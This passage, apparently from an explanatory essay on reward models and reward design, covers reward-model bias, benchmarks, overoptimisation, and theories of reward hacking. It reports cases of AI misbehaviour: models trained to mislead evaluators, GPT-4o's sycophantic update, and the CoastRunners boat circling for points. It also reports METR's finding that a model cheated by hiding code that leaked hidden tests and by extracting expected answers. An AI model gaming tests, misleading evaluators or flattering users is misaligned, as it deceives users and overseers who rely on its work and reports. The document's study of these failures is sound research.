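The base network doesn't explain every bias. Skywork-8B, ArmoRM-8B and INF-ORM-70B all come from the Llama 3 family, but on WinoGender Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while ArmoRM-8B and INF-ORM-70B had no significant lean. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute such differences mostly to individual training runs. For racial and religious stereotypes, however, they found that a model's base family predicted its bias better than its general quality did. Families also differ in age and in the preference data developers use with them, so this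 comparison alone can't separate the effect of the base network from the effects of those differences. The controlled experiment with Llama and Gemma can separate them, at least for agency and communion.

### What the benchmarks test

RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, contains prompts about chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A model's score is essentially the share of pairs in which it ranks the chosen answer higher. RewardBench 2 is harder. A model has to find the best of several answers, some of them very similar, and one part of the test also sets requirements for the gaps between scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from 2025, reports these results:

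| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 |

Strong models now score close to the maximum on RewardBench, so it hardly separates them any more. Checking whether an answer follows precise instructions remains difficult. The last model in the table scored 66.2% on that part of RewardBench 2.

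A high RewardBench score doesn't rule out the biases above. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that RewardBench scores correlated strongly with accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics (rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.78), but had effectively no correlation with the size of gender bias on WinoGender (−0.09).

A reward model's high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt, and the reward model ranks 99 of them perfectly but gives the top score to the worst one, which cites an invented study. The 100 answers form 4,950 pairs, and the model is wrong only about the 99 pairs that include the worst answer. Its accuracy is 98%, but a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer gets the worst one. Training a policy to maximize the score carries the same risk.

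Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, although training depends on it. Test pairs often contain answers that are easy to tell apart, while a policy in training produces many similar ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites several studies in which RewardBench results correlated weakly or even inversely with performance in use. Its own comparison of 31 open reward models found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Because this compares benchmark scores with each other, it is only indirect evidence about the policies trained with these models.

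### Better data as a remedy

The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* thinks the main problem is poor preference data. It gathered 40 million public comparisons and selected 26 million in two stages:

1. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have code run to see whether it worked. The team trained a reward model, looked for its errors, and had language models label similar pairs using the human labels as examples. It repeated this eight times.
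2. Reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions without further human checks.

The largest gains came from careful human annotation. In a test on one round of the first stage, the starting reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. Selecting data with language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points. Annotation by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4, and annotation by people who followed the full protocol raised it by 3.2. The amount of data mattered much less, and 12 million extra pairs without selection gave no improvement over the starting model.

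The bias towards style also shrank. On RM-Bench, the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 scored 74.2% on normal pairs but only 49.3% on hard ones. The V2 model of the same size and base scored 95.0% on normal pairs and 86.5% on hard ones. This is good evidence that better data can greatly reduce the influence of length and formatting. The base network still made a difference. The Qwen-based model of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored only 70.1% on hard pairs.

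The seven benchmarks don't measure preference for agency or communion, or closeness to the opinions of particular groups, and they don't test gender and occupational stereotypes as StereoSet does. Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined only the older Skywork model in detail. The second-stage filter could even preserve such biases. It kept a pair without further checks when the current reward model's preference matched the pair's label, so a stereotype present in both the reward model and the data would pass.

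The team also reversed the labels of the roughly 14 million pairs it had discarded and added these pairs to the training data, which raised the average across the seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a label corrects an error if the answer originally preferred contains a wrong sum or broken code, but if the pair is two poems, it may only replace one person's taste with another's. The higher benchmark average isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

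## What happens when a policy is trained against the learned score

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers that researchers have already collected. During policy training, the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, and the policy changes in response to the scores. This causes two problems, even for a reward model that predicts raters' choices well. The top-scoring answers tend to be ones the model has overrated, and as training continues, the policy's answers look less and less like those raters compared.

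### Picking the best of many answers

*Best-of-n sampling* shows the first problem without any training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the answers' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score equals the true quality plus an independent random error with the same standard deviation. The reward model then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

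If the developer picks the best of 100 answers, the winner's score averages 3.55 but its true quality averages only 1.77. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When quality X and error Z are independent, normal and average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

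When quality and error have equal variances, we should expect half of a high score to be error. The errors average out over all 100 answers, but an answer with a large positive error is more likely to get the highest score.

Selection still helps here, because the winner's true quality keeps rising with n. Quality falls only if the reward model makes a different kind of error. Suppose one answer in 1,000 cites an invented study. Its true quality is −2, but the reward model scores it at 8 because the citation looks impressive.

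| Answers sampled | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's true quality, random errors only | Winner's true quality, with the invented studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

The invented studies lower the reward model's accuracy on random pairs by only about 0.15 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. But a sample of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one that cites an invented study, and whenever it does, such an answer gets the highest score. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by raising the probability of these answers until the policy writes them routinely.

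### The curves of 2022

This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to find out how quickly this happens. They needed the true value of a policy's answers at many points in training, and human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

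The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets the early gains, and β sets how fast losses build up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and sampling more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain and probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

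Several things changed the curves:

- **Larger reward models** reached a higher peak and lost less afterwards. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and β fell smoothly as they grew.
- **More comparisons** also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times gave no improvement, whereas four times as many comparisons did. The researchers found no clean formula for the effect of data.
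- **A larger policy** gained less from optimisation, having started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in early gains to random error, as in the first columns of the table above, and most of the later decline to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

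The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment is only another reward model, and one of their examples shows why that is a weakness. The prompt was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored that at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment's curves therefore measure how far one network's scores depart from another's. Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend.

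### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They prove that if the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal curve, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit reflects how far the policy may move. The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nobody can use the data to find anything better than the best of those.

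Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38%. For the same reason, a developer should let K grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K uses less optimisation than the comparisons could support, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than its square root when the labels were noisy. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root of log M specifically. They used no human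 labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

Their theory also helps explain the decline in the 2022 curves. In their model, if a proxy scores every answer at its expected reward given the comparisons, the true reward levels off as K grows but never falls. A shortage of data therefore doesn't cause a decline unless the network also scores some answers higher than the evidence justifies. Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and others, who found a similar rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimization.

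### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached the problem from the other end and asked which proxies could never mislead. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement under one and makes things worse under the other.

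"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either cleans each room or leaves it. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a plan above one that cleans more rooms.

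The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, this plan earns 1.5 points from the owner and 0.5 from the proxy. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from each, so the proxy gives a higher score to the plan the owner values less.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the set includes all policies, including random ones, then two reward functions that are not hackable must rank every policy identically, unless one of them is constant. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Changing a random policy's probabilities can make one action slightly less frequent and another slightly more frequent, in any ratio. Unless the two reward functions put the same relative value on every action, some such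 change will raise one return and lower the other. Restricting the set to policies that are close to optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because the same argument applies to small changes among those.

Language models sample their words, so the theorem applies to them. For single answers, a safe reward model would have to equal the true reward, apart from a positive multiplier shared by all prompts and a constant for each prompt. That is much more than anyone can expect from a network fitted to a finite set of choices.

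Skalse and colleagues also found a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies, where a safe proxy that differs from the true reward can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' average counts of each action in each state do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If one of the two scores higher under the true reward, a proxy must rank them in the same order, reverse the order, or give them equal scores, which would make the proxy constant across both policies.

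Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is very strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. The definition also treats a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward the same as the reverse, although the first is usually harmless. A robot learning to wash dishes would fit that case if it solved climate change instead, but this is unlikely to happen. The theorem therefore shows that almost every proxy could mislead somewhere, but it doesn't predict whether a particular training run will go wrong.

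*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what developers worry about. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, a policy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the invented-studies example, the scores correlate with true quality at about 0.68. Picking the best of 100 answers isn't reward hacking by this definition, since it improves on a random answer, but picking the best of 1,000 is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same standard in its guarantee that the best policy for a proxy corrected by its method does at least as well as the reference policy.

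### Remedies for an inaccurate reward model

If almost any learned reward could mislead, a developer can either limit the optimisation, for example with the KL penalty, or make the score more accurate on the outputs the policy is moving towards. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, a stronger one stopped the policy earlier, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as with no penalty. They conclude that the penalty works like ending training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

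Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop. The proxy score doesn't show this because it keeps rising, so someone has to judge the policy's answers by other means. The formula from Aouad and colleagues shows how the limit should grow with the data, but the limit's actual value depends on p, which is hard to measure.

Fresh labels on the current policy's answers, which the Pong agent with the endless rallies lacked, improve the score itself. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy travels a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

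$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

Two stages add 0.69βd, four add 1.39βd and eight add 2.08βd, so each doubling adds the same amount while requiring twice as many rounds of labelling. This estimate, which the researchers did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Adding stages does not reduce the early losses from random error.

Ensembles like the one in the 2017 experiments reduce random error. In the example without invented studies, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the true quality of the best of 100 answers from 1.77 to 2.24. A more cautious developer can use the lowest of the four scores, so an answer does well only if every model rates it highly. Neither method helps if all four models score invented studies at 8, which is quite likely when they share training data or a pretrained network. Aouad and colleagues cite research that supports using ensembles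 to reduce over-optimisation, and Oprea and Bâra conclude from their literature review that ensembles make reward models more robust but still leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

### Accurate approval of the wrong thing

These remedies either help the reward model predict approval or stop training before its predictions fail. They do much less when the reward model predicts approval correctly but the raters are wrong to approve. Developers can find out which problem they have by showing the policy's highest-scoring answers to raters. Most people would reject the tornado as an answer to the riddle, so the proxy's model of approval was inaccurate. If raters approve of an answer and a slower, better-equipped check shows it is wrong, the raters made the mistake, and the reward model may be perfectly accurate.

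Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this second problem using two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write their own tests. The 35 reading evaluators and 10 programming students earned more for correct judgements.

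For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. After reinforcement learning, evaluators approved of more answers, but the answers were barely more often correct. The evaluators' false-positive rate, meaning how often they accepted a wrong answer, rose in all three experiments:

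| Training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness, accuracy improved and the false-positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect. The programming result is weaker evidence about reward models, because training there used a stand-in for human judgement that rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests.

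In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the full version, they acknowledge that their evidence is only partial, but consider the bugs enough to put the study's conclusions in doubt. The figures in the table therefore can't support a claim about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

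*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace. Before RLHF, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, did similar amounts of harm. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, while vague "weasel words" became less misleading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of misplaced approval is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

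The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is an early assessment without figures, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed.

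Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on standard evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signs from users, a decision it later called wrong. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted these users' immediate approval would have given the new model high scores.

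In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic yes and regret quitting a month later. The thumbs-up accurately records the user's reaction to the answer, but it comes too early to reflect how the advice turned out.

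### Giving raters more to go on

When raters approve of answers they shouldn't, the developer needs to improve their judgements, not the reward model's predictions of them. If an answer has a checkable result, the developer can give raters more time and better tools to check it. This raised the benchmark scores of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on such labels would mislead people less.

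Advice is harder to check because its results arrive later, if at all. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulated hindsight to reduce the misalignment that RLHF can cause. In the job example, this would mean judging the advice in light of a plausible account of what happened next, so the judgement would depend on how realistic the simulation was. Another approach is debate, in which one AI system can point out flaws in another's answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which an AI system supplies the feedback instead of a person.

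OpenAI changed its release process by adding tests for sycophancy and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block launches over problems of behaviour or personality, even when tests with users look good. A KL penalty would also have offered some protection, but it would have restrained welcome changes just as much. To distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, OpenAI had to apply a standard other than its users' approval. It had one in its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy.

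## How environment-defined rewards differ

A program that checks whether the answer to a sum is 42 gives the same reward whether or not the response is flattering. It doesn't predict human approval, so it avoids the errors a reward model makes in predicting it. But someone still has to choose the sum, supply the correct answer and decide to ignore the rest of the response. Those choices can also be wrong, and training will reinforce responses that exploit the mistakes, just as it does with a reward model's mistakes.

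### Scores, formulas and checks

*Game scores* are the oldest of the three main kinds. The game's author wrote the scoring rule for human players, and researchers borrow it because it is ready-made and gives immediate feedback, but they often edit it. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a model directly to Atari rewards, they clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only whether each was positive or negative. Clipping gives a 10-point target the same reward as a 200-point one, although the game's author made the second worth twenty times as much.

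*Simulator formulas* score a simulated body by its physical measurements. The formulas in the 2017 robot tasks combined distances, positions and velocities, and the researchers could drop a term such as the torque penalty when it didn't suit the experiment.

*Automatic checks* compare an output with a stored standard, such as a reference answer or a set of *unit tests*, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check what it returns. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on these checks.

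### Training reasoning models on checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. The company started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. Each answer could earn an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between set markers. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

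For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive advantage A makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal. Setting the reward for a correct answer to 10 instead of 1 would not change these numbers, so the designer doesn't have to decide how large the reward should be. But the formula also ignores how much each question matters, so an error in a drug dose and an error in a crossword clue count the same, as they can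 under Bradley-Terry scores.

Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

Their choice of reward limited what they could train on. The data for the later R1 model included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, along with programming tasks. They excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The mathematics reward depended on the final answer, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning earned the full reward. The science questions had four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

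Programming-contest sites don't publish their original tests, so the team had to build its own. The team had an earlier language model write programs that generated candidate tests, removed the invalid ones using solutions known to be correct, and selected those that exposed flaws in solutions known to be wrong.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the accuracy reward did not penalize either problem. For R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but the team kept it because people prefer readable reasoning, so this simple formula encodes a human value judgment.

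### Where each kind of reward can go wrong

A game score is correct by definition when it follows the game's rules, as when a boat hits a target and the score rises by the specified number of points. It can fail only by not serving the purpose a designer uses it for. A reward model can fail in that way too, because raters may prefer bad answers, but it can also mispredict what raters prefer.

Like a test suite, a finished reward model is a fixed rule, and it normally gives the same text the same score every time. It can be mistaken only because its developer uses it to predict people's choices. A test suite can be mistaken in the same way when somebody treats a pass as evidence of how a program will do beyond the tests. For example, if a suite checks a sorting function on five lists, a program that has memorised the five correct outputs will pass without being able to sort. The tests ran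 correctly, but the pass was a poor prediction of how the program handles other lists.

A reward rule can also run differently from how it was written. In an early collection of coding problems, some tests could fail for no good reason depending on the operating system or Python version. An engineer who found this fault would fix it, even though the failures are correct if the reward is defined as whatever the program returns.

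| | Environment-defined reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | People write a rule or borrow one | Developers fit a network to recorded choices |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The same rule applies, even to cases its author never considered | The network extrapolates from its training data and pretraining, sometimes badly |
| Cost | Experts' time to write and check the rule; running it may be cheap or slow | Raters' time and fitting; each score then takes one pass through a network |
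| Revision | Edit the rule | Collect comparisons and refit, which may also move other scores |
| Typical failure | The policy satisfies the rule but not its purpose | The policy finds outputs that the model overrates, or that raters wrongly approve of |

Rule-based rewards can be slow to compute. At DeepSeek, the rule-based scoring needed no model in GPU memory but took so long that the team ran it alongside other stages of training. Slow evaluation also kept Guo and colleagues from applying large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering.

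### The boat that circled for points

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress, though most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei say they included the game in a racing benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect that aim.

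The trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as the target reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

Circling the lagoon can earn more points than racing. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the course takes 100 seconds and has 20 targets worth 100 points each, while a lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three such targets. Racing earns 2,000 points, and circling for the same time earns 3,000. With these rewards, a better learning algorithm would just learn to circle sooner.

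DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that was not based on a potential. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, a boat that returns to its starting point gains no net shaping reward, because it loses on the way back whatever it earned on the way out. In this case the boat keeps the points it earns for hitting targets, so it can raise its score by returning to hit them again.

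OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat's circling. That seems likely, but only if raters see enough of the race to notice that the boat never finishes. In the 2017 experiments, raters saw clips of one or two seconds, and a short clip of a boat hitting a target looks like good play.

### Tests that reject correct code

Unit tests seem less open to dispute than game scores because they come from working software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a bug, changes the code, and succeeds only if the new code passes every hidden test. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

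For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- **Tests that were too narrow** (35.5%) demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One description asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed.
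- **Tests that were too wide** (18.8%) checked for things that the description left out. One described a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- **Other flaws** accounted for the remaining 5.1%.

The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed. The 82 or so flawed problems are 16% of the 500, and the problems that nobody re-examined may include more. If a model could not fairly solve any of those 82, its highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

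Models can pass a flawed test because they saw the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced that parameter. The benchmark recorded a pass whether the model worked out the solution or remembered it.

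OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers and agents disagreed most about tests that were too lenient, which was the engineers' most common complaint on 9.4% of tasks and the agents' on 4.1%.

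By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they failed at most 19.7%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

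Deciding whether a test is fair takes judgement, even though running it doesn't. A test's fairness depends on how much a competent programmer should infer from the surrounding code, and trained engineers didn't always agree on this. To audit the tests, OpenAI had to go back to collecting human opinions and resolving their differences.

Both audits covered tests used for evaluation, but similar tests also serve as training rewards. For example, DeepSeek's data for R1 included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, each with unit tests. If a test is too narrow, a correct solution gets a reward of zero and training makes it less likely, while a test that is too lenient makes incomplete solutions more likely.

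### One model, three time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

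| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Someone has to decide what each task forbids. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

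Each of the three methods can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, though nobody knows whether that's true. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as the same as doing the work. Leaving out the attempts would be reasonable if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR having caught the cheating.

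METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions at their request.

### Can a reward express every goal?

A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat race, and better tests would fix many of the coding problems. Richard Sutton's much more ambitious *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

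Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this holds for a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The preferences must satisfy five conditions, the first four of which are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms for rational choice.

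| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A verdict on every pair, even if the verdict is indifference | One that treats justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | No cycles | Preferring poem A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options never changes their order | Paying extra for certainty |
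| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any risk of death, however small, for a minor benefit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting a step first changes the gap in value between two futures only by a fixed discount for that step | Wanting the heating to come on exactly once a day |

Preferences satisfy all five if and only if some reward r and discount γ, each depending only on the current step, reproduce them through

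$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where u is the value of a history, t is its first step and h is everything that follows. The discount for each step must lie between 0 and 1.

The heating example shows what the fifth condition excludes. Suppose a day is worth 1 if the heating comes on once and 0 if it comes on twice or not at all. Switching it on must then earn a reward of 1. But switching it on twice is worth 1 + γ, which can't be less than 1 because γ can't be negative, so the formula can't rank twice below once. A reward that depended on the whole history could do so, because it could depend on how many times the heating had already come on. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough if rewards may depend on everything that has happened, but point out that an agent with limited memory might not be able to compute such rewards.

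Independence is the condition that people break most famously. Many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let nothing be worth 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the values of $1 million and $5 million. The two choices then require

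$$0.11\,u_1>0.10\,u_5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10\,u_5>0.11\,u_1$$

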